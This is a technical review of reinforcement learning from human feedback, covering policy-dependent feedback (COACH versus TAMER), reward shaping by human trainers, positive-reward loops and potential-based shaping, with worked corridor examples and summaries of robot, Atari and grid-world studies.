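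Atari experiments often include "sticky" actions, where the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time regardless of the agent's choice. HL-Gauss outperformed squared error with this added randomness, but the two did about equally well without it.

In the test closest to human feedback, Farebrother and colleagues added a random number between 0 and η to each reward in recorded Atari games, with η set to 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Performance fell as the noise increased, but more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

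This noise had a positive mean, so it combined random error with bias. At η = 1, it added an average of 0.5 to the reward at every step, which comes to a discounted total of 50 for an agent that keeps playing forever at γ = 0.99. The random part has a standard deviation of 0.29 per step, but only about 2 in the discounted sum. An agent trained on these rewards has a strong incentive to prolong the game, whatever loss function it uses. The slower decline with HL-Gauss could reflect greater tolerance of random error, a different response to the added incentive, or both. Noise drawn from between −η/2 and η/2 would have isolated the random error.

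## Feedback that depends on what the agent already does

Many human trainers give policy-dependent feedback, meaning that their response to an action changes with how well the agent already behaves. They praise an improvement only until it is routine, and may later scold the agent for an action they used to praise. COACH is built for this kind of feedback, but corrections for noisy rewards don't fit it because they assume a fixed reward underneath the noise. Collecting more feedback doesn't reveal a stable average, because the average changes as the agent learns.

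Researchers had long noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue is one possible explanation, but that professional animal trainers cut back on purpose. They learn to phase out praise once a behavior becomes a habit, to scale rewards to the size of the improvement, and to reward a partly correct action only until the animal can do better. An algorithm that handles changing feedback badly will therefore have trouble with skilled teachers as well as careless ones.

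### How fading praise can undo a correct action

In cell 3 of the five-cell corridor, the agent should step right. Suppose the trainer's first signal, worth 0.4, comes late and gets credited to a step left. The agent then explores by stepping right five times, and the trainer's praise halves each time, from 1 down to 0.0625.

Two learners receive these six signals. One treats them as reward. Like TAMER, it predicts the next signal for each action and prefers the action with the higher prediction. Its learning rate is 0.5, and the stray signal leaves its estimate for stepping left at 0.2. The other treats the signals as advantage and uses the COACH update with a learning rate of 1. Its policy has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0, and it steps right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)).

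| Latest praise for stepping right | Reward learner: estimate for right | Reward learner: estimate for left | Advantage learner: probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 0.0625 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 67% |

After five correct steps, all praised, the reward learner's estimate is higher for stepping left than for stepping right. Its estimate for stepping right fell as the praise faded, while its estimate for stepping left is out of date. Keeping every signal in a replay buffer only delays the problem, since the five signals for stepping right average 0.39, just below the stray 0.4 for stepping left. For the advantage learner, even weak praise slightly raises the probability of stepping right, so that probability never falls.

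The advantage learner can also cope with a trainer who becomes harder to please. If f(a) is the feedback for action a, the average COACH update in a state is proportional to

Σ π(a | s) f(a) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ f(a) ∇ π(a | s)

If a stricter trainer lowers the feedback for every action by the same amount c, this sum changes by −c Σ ∇π(a | s), which is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, only the differences in feedback between actions matter.

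If the trainer scolds the reward learner for stepping left, the learner's estimate for that action drops and it goes back to stepping right. But according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Loftin and colleagues found in 2016 that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore incorrect ones. If the trainer ignores the step left and the algorithm doesn't update on steps without feedback, the estimate stays at 0.2 and the agent keeps going left until it happens to explore.

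The same thing can happen without a misplaced signal if there are three actions. Suppose they are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent nearly always takes the worst. The middle action then has an advantage of about 0.5 and earns praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, that action's advantage is about 0 and the middle action's is about −0.5. A reward learner that stored 0.5 for the middle action before switching to the best one will return to the middle action when praise for the best one has faded.

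The effect of reduced praise also depends on whether the praise becomes weaker or only less frequent. TAMER learns only from steps that receive feedback, so its estimates don't fall when a trainer gives full praise less often, but the estimates of an algorithm that records silence as a reward of 0 will fall. Silence doesn't have a fixed meaning, either. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Cederborg and colleagues in which the instructions to trainers changed what their silence meant, and agents had to interpret it accordingly to perform well.

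### The same step after good and bad behaviour

To separate policy-dependent feedback from fatigue, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell by the shortest route that avoided some green cells. After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so the feedback had no effect on it. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the best route. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had and showed them examples. The dog behaved that way for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

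If people judged each action by a fixed standard, the first step of the third episode would have earned about the same score from all three groups. It didn't:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean score for the same step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Fatigue can't explain the difference, because everyone had seen the same number of episodes. Scores in the bad-behaviour group differed significantly from those in the alright and good groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

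The result is strong evidence against a fixed reward function, but the scores don't match the advantage either. For a dog that always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of 0, yet people gave it −18.3. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve, or losing patience with an animal that had ignored them for two episodes. If the scores had matched the advantage, a drop from good to alright would have received the lowest score, but it didn't. The advantage correctly predicts that the sign of the feedback can change with the dog's record, but it is only a rough model of the size.

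More recent work with real-time feedback, such as Ji and Chen's 2025 study, also finds that people's standards shift. Their method, *Pref-GUIDE*, turns trainers' scores into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart. If a trainer has become stricter, both scores drop by about the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. However, their data don't show whether standards rise with the agent's skill or drift with the trainer's mood or tiredness. In their 2026 study, Zhu, Meger and Dudek expected people to react more slowly to an agent they have come to trust. If they do, the timing of feedback also depends on the policy.

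### A robot trained with both algorithms

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH and TAMER to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send signals of +1, +4 or −1. Three behaviours, such as following a pink ball, could be taught directly. The other two had to be taught in stages. In one, the robot learned to approach and turn away from the ball, then did the same with a cylinder, and finally had to move back and forth between them. In the other, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder.

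COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three that were taught directly. It tended to forget earlier lessons, so the trainer had to repeat them. After learning about the cylinder, for example, the robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed for, and the paper describes the results without scores. The two algorithms also assigned credit over different spans of time. COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades by a factor λ at each step. For signals of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit in about half a second. For +4 it was 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of the full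 credit. TAMER spread each signal over actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues expected it to fail at lure training for this reason, so that failure is not evidence about fading praise.

They designed a cleaner test, in which the robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which TAMER added up into one large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and it then moved forward. TAMER consistently unlearned the staying behaviour in this scenario.

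A made-up example shows how a reward can have this effect. Suppose TAMER predicts 10 for staying and 5 for moving forward when both objects are in view. The trainer rewards staying with a single press, which is worth 1, so the prediction for staying is 9 too high. If the update closes 60% of that gap, the prediction drops to 4.6, below the 5 for moving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

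This failure occurs because TAMER treats the strength of the trainer's signal as a measure of how good the action is, when it also depends on how much encouragement the trainer thinks the robot still needs. The regression works as intended, moving the prediction towards the latest signal. A trainer who always pressed the button the same number of times would avoid the problem. Runaway value estimates are not involved, because TAMER doesn't bootstrap.

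### Fifteen minutes of bowling

Deep TAMER makes the same assumption about feedback. Warnell and colleagues tested it on the Atari game Bowling, and it succeeded where two standard algorithms had failed. In the game, a player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. A neural network, trained in advance on game images, compressed the two latest screens into 100 numbers. A small second network used these numbers to predict the trainer's feedback for each of four actions.

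Nine people each practiced for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, and a trainer gave a signal roughly every 25 steps. Deep TAMER treated every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds between a step and the signal about it as equally likely, so each signal became the label for about 76 steps. Each step's weight was the probability that the signal referred to it, 0.05 / 3.8 = 1.3%. Deep TAMER kept all the labels in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it every 10 steps.

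This choice of delay can strongly affect performance. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, report that a uniform spread from 0.28 to 4 seconds worked well in Bowling, while a gamma distribution, which gives some delays more credit than others, did far worse. An agent trained with the wrong delays could look like one whose trainer is inconsistent.

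On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did. Double DQN and A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that runs many copies of the game at once, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. According to Warnell and colleagues, they also fail at this game after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game's own rewards are rare. The original TAMER, which uses a linear model, failed with five trainers.

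These results count against the idea that an agent needs long-run values, or a model of policy-dependent feedback, to learn from people. But Bowling is an easy case for TAMER, because each throw starts from the same position and a trainer can judge most actions within seconds. Double DQN and A3C learned from the sparse game score and never reached a good policy, so their failure doesn't show that their value functions became unstable. Training also stopped after 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether performance would have collapsed later as praise faded.

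### Forgetting in Minecraft

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports a comparison in the game Minecraft that was less favourable to Deep TAMER. Two of the paper's authors trained agents with Deep COACH, Deep TAMER and the original linear COACH. The agent saw the game's images and could move forward or turn left or right. In one task it had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge. The first task had five trials and the second had three.

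In the first task, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to reach the block consistently after a few episodes. Linear COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. Treating feedback as advantage can evidently fail if the policy model is too simple or assigns too much probability to one action.

Deep COACH did better than Deep TAMER on the second task, patrolling a room. It learned the task in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER moved around the edge but stopped often, and in some trials it forgot the behaviour and never recovered. Late in training, the Deep COACH agent also sometimes cut through the middle of the room, but it almost always corrected itself after a few more updates.

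Fading praise is one possible reason for the permanent forgetting in Deep TAMER, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The paper also describes how Deep TAMER spread each signal over 0.2 to 2 seconds of behaviour, so the credit for successive signals overlapped. Feedback meant for a left turn could also count for a right turn, and the agent got stuck turning back and forth. A network can also overwrite old skills as it learns new ones. Gradual loss of plasticity is an unlikely cause in runs of a few hundred steps. The difference in how often the two methods forget is uncertain because there were only three trials and the trainers knew which algorithm they had designed.

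The paper attributes the lapses in Deep COACH to a small set of updates from its replay buffer. Policy-dependent feedback may make such updates more likely. When Deep COACH reuses an old signal, it multiplies the update by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time, to allow for the change in policy. If the trainer praised a clumsy but improved action when its probability was 0.2, and its probability is now 0.8, the old praise counts four times as much, although the trainer might no longer give it. The ratio corrects for the change in how often the agent takes the action, but not for any change in the trainer's standard.

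Another possible cause is that the trainer can't see how strongly the policy favors an action. The agent always took its most probable action, so one with a probability of 40% looked as firmly established as one with 99%. Deep COACH also rewarded the agent for keeping the probabilities close to equal, so that it would respond quickly to feedback. If a trainer stopped praising an action while its probability was still low, one bad update could overturn the policy. The trainers did give less feedback as the agent improved, with a brief increase when it began to forget.

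### Advantage feedback in a value function

TAMER and COACH don't learn long-run values. If an ordinary actor-critic algorithm treats policy-dependent feedback as reward, its critic can become accurate and useless at the same time. Suppose a trainer's feedback equals the advantage exactly. In any state, the average over the agent's own actions is

Σ π(a | s) A(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − V(s) = 0

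The expected feedback is 0 at every step, so the correct value of every state is also 0, whether the agent is a beginner or an expert. A critic that predicts 0 everywhere has no value error, but it carries no information about the task. The policy can still improve, because when both predictions are 0, the TD error f + γV(s′) − V(s) equals f, and the actor's update becomes the COACH update.

Trainers often give a lot of praise at first and then less over time. Say a trainer initially gives +1 for every correct step, so that at γ = 0.9 the critic learns a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the trainer then stops giving feedback, each correct step has a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 until the critic catches up. If the trainer is equally silent after every action, these errors cancel out on average in the actor's update, although they make it noisier. The value estimates still fall from 10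 to 0, so a graph of them would show a collapse even if the agent behaved as well as before and its true score hadn't changed.

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) used human feedback this way to train a simulated prosthetic arm. The arm had to follow signals recorded from the muscles of one able-bodied person. A trainer compared the arm's position with a target and pressed a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. If the trainer pressed nothing, the reward was 0. After less than 10 minutes of interaction, the arm stayed close to the target for most of a separate test.

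Pilarski and colleagues warned that prolonged inconsistency from a trainer could spoil a good policy. The actor draws each joint's velocity a from a normal distribution and learns its mean μ and standard deviation σ. They expected inconsistent feedback to raise the TD error δ, which would increase σ and make the arm's movements more random. Zhang and colleagues later described this as a finding, but Pilarski's experiment didn't vary the trainer's consistency.

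The update rule supports only part of the warning. The change in σ is proportional to

δ [ (a − μ)² / σ² − 1 ]

The expression in brackets averages to 0 over the actor's own choices, so the updates don't favour a wider spread if δ is the same for every action. They favour a wider spread only if unusual actions have higher TD errors than typical ones. But larger errors also cause larger random changes to both μ and σ, which could degrade a policy that had already settled.

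Shah and colleagues tested Q-learning, which also learns long-run values, in a 10 × 10 grid world with three kinds of simulated feedback: the reward for the step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage. Q-learning and their own episodic version of COACH earned high average rewards over 10 runs with all three. TAMER did poorly with one-step reward, as expected, because it looks only one step ahead. It also had difficulty with advantage.

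Q-learning works with the 1-or-0 signal because an agent that always matches the intended policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mismatch removes a term. This holds only if the task never ends. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent may earn more by going round in circles, a common problem when trainers shape behaviour with rewards.

Q-learning's success with advantage feedback is more surprising, since the reward changes every time the policy does. One reason may be that an agent following the best policy has no incentive to change, because the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less. Shah and colleagues could not prove that Q-learning reaches that policy, because its rewards and policy keep changing each other, but they suggest that gradually lowering the learning rate might help.

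The simulated trainer also gave feedback at every step. Each run had 150 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, for a maximum of 150,000 signals. In a small grid, that is enough for exploration to keep correcting the estimates of actions the agent rarely takes. The reward learner in the corridor went wrong because one such estimate was out of date. The Minecraft trainers gave fewer than 100 signals and the Bowling trainers about 1,000, far too few to update the estimate for every action on every kind of screen.

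Shah and colleagues found sub-optimal behaviour in the original COACH that comes from the algorithm, not the trainers. The algorithm doesn't discount later updates, so it behaves as if the discount factor γ were 1. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, which means γ must be above 0.6. COACH may go left even when the task's γ is lower than that.

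Simulations give conflicting results on which algorithm is more robust. Shah and colleagues note that TAMER performed well with advantage feedback in other experiments. MacGlashan and colleagues also ran tests with simulated trainers, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the results show that convergence depends critically on whether the feedback is the type the algorithm assumes. With a real trainer, the type is hard to know in advance, and the dog experiment suggests that it won't match any of the three exactly.

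## Reward shaping by human trainers

Praise that doesn't fade can also mislead an agent. If a trainer keeps praising every step in the right direction, the agent may earn more reward by going back and repeating those steps than by finishing the task.

Animal trainers use "shaping" to mean rewarding closer and closer approximations of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, it usually has the narrower meaning of combining the trainer's signal and the environment's reward into a single reward, as Knox and Stone explain in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (2010). Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, use it for any way of building advice into learning. Reward shaping, the kind that affects value functions, adds reward for intermediate behaviour to guide learning.

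Reward shaping lets human trainers give an agent feedback before it reaches the goal. Without shaping, an agent that moves left or right at random in the five-cell corridor needs 20 steps on average to get from cell 1 to the goal, and it learns nothing about the task until it arrives. In larger tasks, reaching the goal can take far longer.

People also give shaping rewards without being asked to. Knox and Stone told participants to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible, using one key for reward and another for punishment, and let them choose their own strategy. Participants' accounts were consistent with rewarding the moves they would have made themselves and punishing the others.

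### A loop that pays better than the goal

Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step away from it. These signals are the only reward, and the episode ends at the goal. From cell 4, finishing is worth 1. But the agent could also step back to cell 3, return to cell 4 and keep doing this forever. Each round trip earns −0.5 and then +1, so from cell 4 the loop is worth

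(γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 0.4 / 0.19 = 2.11, more than twice the value of finishing. The loop is worth more than finishing once γ exceeds about 0.82. Its value is only 0.39 at γ = 0.7 and rises to 24.6 at γ = 0.99.

The trainer has made no mistakes, and the value function can be perfectly accurate. It predicts a return of 2.11 from cell 4 and the agent receives 2.11, but the true score is 0. Double Q-learning or a more stable network would only help the agent find the loop more reliably.

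As with the mistaken praise described earlier, the agent may reach the goal for a while before this happens. If all values start at 0 and γ is 0.9, the agent doesn't turn back until the third round of Bellman updates, so an experimenter would see performance collapse after early success.

A task reward of 1 for reaching the goal would raise the value of finishing to 2, still less than the loop's 2.11. Harsher scolding works better. At γ = 0.9, a penalty above 0.71 for each step away makes the loop worth less than finishing, even without the task reward. At γ = 0.99, the penalty has to be above 0.97, almost as large as the praise.

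Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a step from s to s′, add

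F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy then stays the same, whatever the potentials are. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of T steps:

Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because the potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. If the last state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same term remains in a task that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ then shrinks to 0.

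The agent's actions can't change the state it starts from, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. For action values, this means

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the actions keep their ranking. Klassen derives this result from the Bellman equation and points out that it holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original task.

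In the corridor, a natural choice is to make the potential minus the number of steps to the goal: −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 for cells 1 to 5. At γ = 0.9, the resulting rewards look much like the trainer's, but the loop has lost its advantage:

| Behaviour | Trainer's reward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step right from cell 3 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Step left from cell 4 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Step from cell 4 into the goal | 1 | 1 |
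| Total for looping forever from cell 4 | 2.11 | 1 |

Finishing and looping now earn exactly the same from shaping, so the task's own reward of 1 for reaching the goal decides between them.

Violating the condition on terminal states can make the agent avoid the goal again. If a programmer subtracts 2 from every potential, including the goal's, finishing from cell 4 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 2.2, counting the task's reward, while looping is worth 3. Subtracting 2 from only the potentials of the first four cells, and leaving the goal's at 0, would do no harm.

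Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), this remains true even with certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead from one state to another. Such rewards can still be harmless in some tasks. At γ = 0.7, for example, the trainer who gives +1 and −0.5 still leads the agent to the goal. Later researchers extended potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the action or the time step.

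### Why spontaneous praise rarely has this form

Potential-based shaping gives the same discounted total from a given state along every route that ends at the goal or goes on forever. The trainer's rewards from cell 4 total 1 for finishing and 2.11 for looping, so no set of potentials can produce them. The praise for the last step would have to be 2.11 to match the loop.

Some potential-based rewards would also seem strange to a trainer. With the potentials in the table, an agent earns 0.4 each time it pushes against the wall in cell 1. The best potential, Φ(s) = V*(s), makes learning easy because every state then has a value of 0, and the agent need only look one step ahead. But a trainer who followed it in the corridor would punish wrong steps, give nothing for correct steps between the first four cells, and give −1 for the step into the goal, which cancels the task's own reward of 1. The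 trainer's reward and the task's reward add up to the advantage under the best policy.

Most human trainers give more praise than punishment, even when the agent performs badly. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 69.8% of the signals were positive. In the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers still gave more positive than negative signals. Knox and Stone found the same pattern among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in the game Tetris and 19 in mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Praise outweighed punishment for 45 of the trainers and equalled it for the other. Even the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear 10 lines a game received more praise than punishment.

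Trainers may not think of praise as something the agent will add up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes a virtual animal-training task that tested whether people teach as if the learner maximises its total reward or as if it takes each signal as a comment on its action. The second idea fitted people's feedback better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues contrast the same two ideas in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. A trainer who uses praise to mean "that was a good move" has no reason to check whether the rewards and punishments cancel out when the agent leaves a state and returns to it.

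### Far-sighted agents and generous trainers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a "positive circuit." In their 2014 article, they tested how much these circuits matter with real trainers.

The researchers started with the 19 people who had trained agents in mountain car. They froze the reward model fitted to each person's signals and trained new agents on it with 15 different discount factors. Each agent had 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. All 19 reward models led to the worst possible score in the last 500 episodes at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99.

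For every trainer, agents earned more predicted human reward per episode, which is the reward they had learned to seek, at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. All five agents that the researchers watched at γ = 1 were going round in circuits. At that setting, agents often did well at first, for varying lengths of time, and then quickly fell to the lowest score. A rise in earned return while the true score falls is the characteristic sign of reward error, and here it accompanied a performance collapse like the one in the corridor.

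These trainers had taught TAMER agents, which look only one step ahead, and might have behaved differently with agents that look further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to train agents live in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. They gave each person's agent a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended after the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

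The agents used VI-TAMER, which recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so their values were close to correct for the current reward model. Success fell as γ rose, and value error can't explain much of that drop. Significantly fewer agents reached the goal all five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0, while the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance. This roughly fits the corridor's threshold of 0.82, although the exact threshold depends on how generous the trainer is.

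Within each group, the agents that never reached the goal had the highest ratios of praise to punishment. The highest ratio at which agents could still reach the goal fell as γ rose. Some trainers evidently adapted. All trainers gave mostly positive reward at γ = 0, but most gave mostly negative reward at γ = 0.99 and 1. One trainer in the 0.9 group said the robot barely responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked.

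Even so, 35 of the 42 fitted reward models (83.3%) contained at least one positive circuit, a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward had created one. Positive circuits are hard to avoid because a single loop is enough, however severe the trainer is elsewhere. The exact success rates are uncertain because each group had only 7 to 10 people, but the mountain-car results support the same conclusion.

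Short-sighted learning works better in such tasks because it compares the praise for each action and never adds up future praise. In cell 4 of the corridor, an agent with γ = 0 compares +1 for stepping right with −0.5 for stepping left, so it steps right and finishes. However, because the agent learns which moves to make but not their purpose, the trainer has to teach the right move in almost every state.

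### Making the goal a new beginning

An agent stops receiving praise once it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone removed that penalty by making the task continuing, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and can keep receiving rewards. In the corridor, an agent that always steps right would then receive +1 at every step. At γ = 0.9, its discounted return would be 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, far more than the 2.11 from looping.

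If a trainer adds the same positive constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, the value of every policy rises by c / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In a task that ends, the same constant favours policies that make episodes last longer.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form, with about 20 people per group. Agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the highest share that reached the goal all five times. The article describes this as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from live human reward.

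The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal. The researchers started agents that had succeeded in training from each of ten cells outside the best route. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values of γ. Different discount factors may have given agents different amounts of experience in the off-route cells, which could have confounded the first test.

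The improvement depended on accurate values. An algorithm can update every state many times per step in a grid of 30 cells, but not in larger tasks. Knox and Stone tested a second algorithm that planned 40 steps ahead from the agent's current position, so nearby cells received most of the updates. In the continuing task with γ = 0.99, its agents took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

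The agent probably stayed where it had already been praised because of an error in its learned values, which generous praise makes worse. All values started at 0. Praise raised the values of the cells near the agent, while cells it had never considered stayed at 0 and so ranked lower. The trainer therefore never got a chance to praise the agent near the goal. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone warn that an agent busy exploring would seem to ignore its trainer.

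With these less accurate agents, switching to a continuing task no longer clearly improved overall performance, but it may have made agents less likely to relapse after succeeding. Among agents that had completed an episode by the shortest route, 7 of 9 later relapsed in the version that ended at the goal, compared with 4 of 11 in the continuing version, though this difference could be due to chance.

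In a task that ends, a trainer can push a far-sighted agent to finish quickly by punishing everything it does. This fails if there is a quicker way to end the task than reaching the goal. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was, and an agent that receives only punishment will jump into it. With VI-TAMER and γ = 0.99, the continuing version of the task again produced much better results. In the version that ended, the less accurate algorithm was significantly more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the goal ten times, probably because it was worse at finding loops of behavior that earn net positive reward, so reducing value error can lower the true score when the reward is wrong.

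Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical uses at the time, and continuing tasks with far-sighted agents as a direction for research.

### Adding praise to the task's own reward

Many tasks already have a correct reward, such as a game score, but it arrives slowly. Human feedback could speed up learning in these tasks without defining the goal. TAMER+RL, a family of methods from Knox and Stone, fits a model Ĥ to a trainer's signals and then uses it to help an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they reported that these combinations could outperform agents that used only Ĥ or only reinforcement learning.

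Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared the four most successful ways of doing this. The base algorithm was SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action that the agent actually takes next. The parameter β sets the strength of the trainer's influence:

| Method | Use of the trainer's model |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ(s, a) to every reward |
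| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ(s, a) to Q(s, a), both in choosing actions and in calculating the TD error |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ(s, a) to Q(s, a) only in choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action that Ĥ rates highest with probability β, and otherwise leaves the choice to the base agent |

A method counted as a full success only if it beat both SARSA and TAMER, in total reward and in performance at the end of training. Action biasing and control sharing did so in mountain car and in cart pole, the pole-balancing task. Reward shaping improved on SARSA in mountain car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even at the best β. Q augmentation fell in between. Methods did better the more they influenced the choice of action and the less they interfered with the value update. The cart-pole result used a model trained by one of the researchers, so it is weak evidence of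 how ordinary trainers would fare.

The corridor shows why action biasing is safer. With γ = 0.9 and the task's own reward, the correct values in cell 4 are 1 for stepping right and 0.81 for stepping left. Adding the trainer's signals with β = 1 gives 2 and 0.31, so the agent steps right and finishes the task. The praise never enters a target, so it can't accumulate around a loop, and the value function still estimates the task's own reward. Bad signals can still send the agent the wrong way, but their effect fades as β shrinks, and the values remain usable.

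Knox and Stone note that Q augmentation is nearly equivalent to a shaping method that uses Ĥ as a potential over both states and actions. This may be why Q augmentation did better than plain reward shaping in cart pole.

In the 2012 paper, a trainer could also step in at any time while the agent was learning from the task. The program increased β in situations similar to those the trainer had recently commented on and lowered it elsewhere. Agents trained this way outperformed SARSA in every condition, but with three runs per condition the differences weren't statistically reliable.

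The harm that added praise can do depends on the task as well as the method. In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) trained a robot's elbow to follow a repeating movement. A person could press keys worth +1 or −0.5, the same uneven values as in the corridor, and in one condition the program added these values to a reward for staying close to the target. Their preliminary results suggested that the human signal could help. The task has no end point, so the uneven values don't give the agent a reason to delay reaching one.

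### Shaping from labelled recordings in Atari games

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) applied reward shaping to two Atari games whose own rewards arrive late. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins come only after the next turn. In Skiing, the player learns only at the end of the run how many gates were missed. A person watched recordings of the agent's play, slowing them down if necessary, and marked actions and states as good or bad, or skipped them if unsure.

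A neural network learned to predict these labels. At each step, the agent received the game's reward, plus 0.2 if it took the action the network predicted to be best and 0.1 if it reached a state the network predicted to be good. The network had ten output branches for each kind of label, each trained on a different sample of those labels, and the program ignored predictions when the branches' outputs differed too much.

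The shaping reward could never be negative, even though the person marked about five actions or states as bad for every good one. An agent that collected the full 0.3 at every step forever would gain a discounted total of 30 at γ = 0.99, while the program limited any single game reward to 1. Xiao and colleagues ran into cycling early in training, when the network had seen few labels. They added a penalty that cancelled the shaping reward whenever successive screens were almost the same. This stops an agent from standing still, but wouldn't necessarily catch one that moves back and forth between clearly different screens.

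Over five runs with the penalty, agents averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert. The best published score for Double DQN was 70.5. In Skiing, the agents averaged −4,400, the same as the expert. The additions stayed at full strength throughout training, so a positive circuit was still possible, but this didn't prevent good play in these two games.

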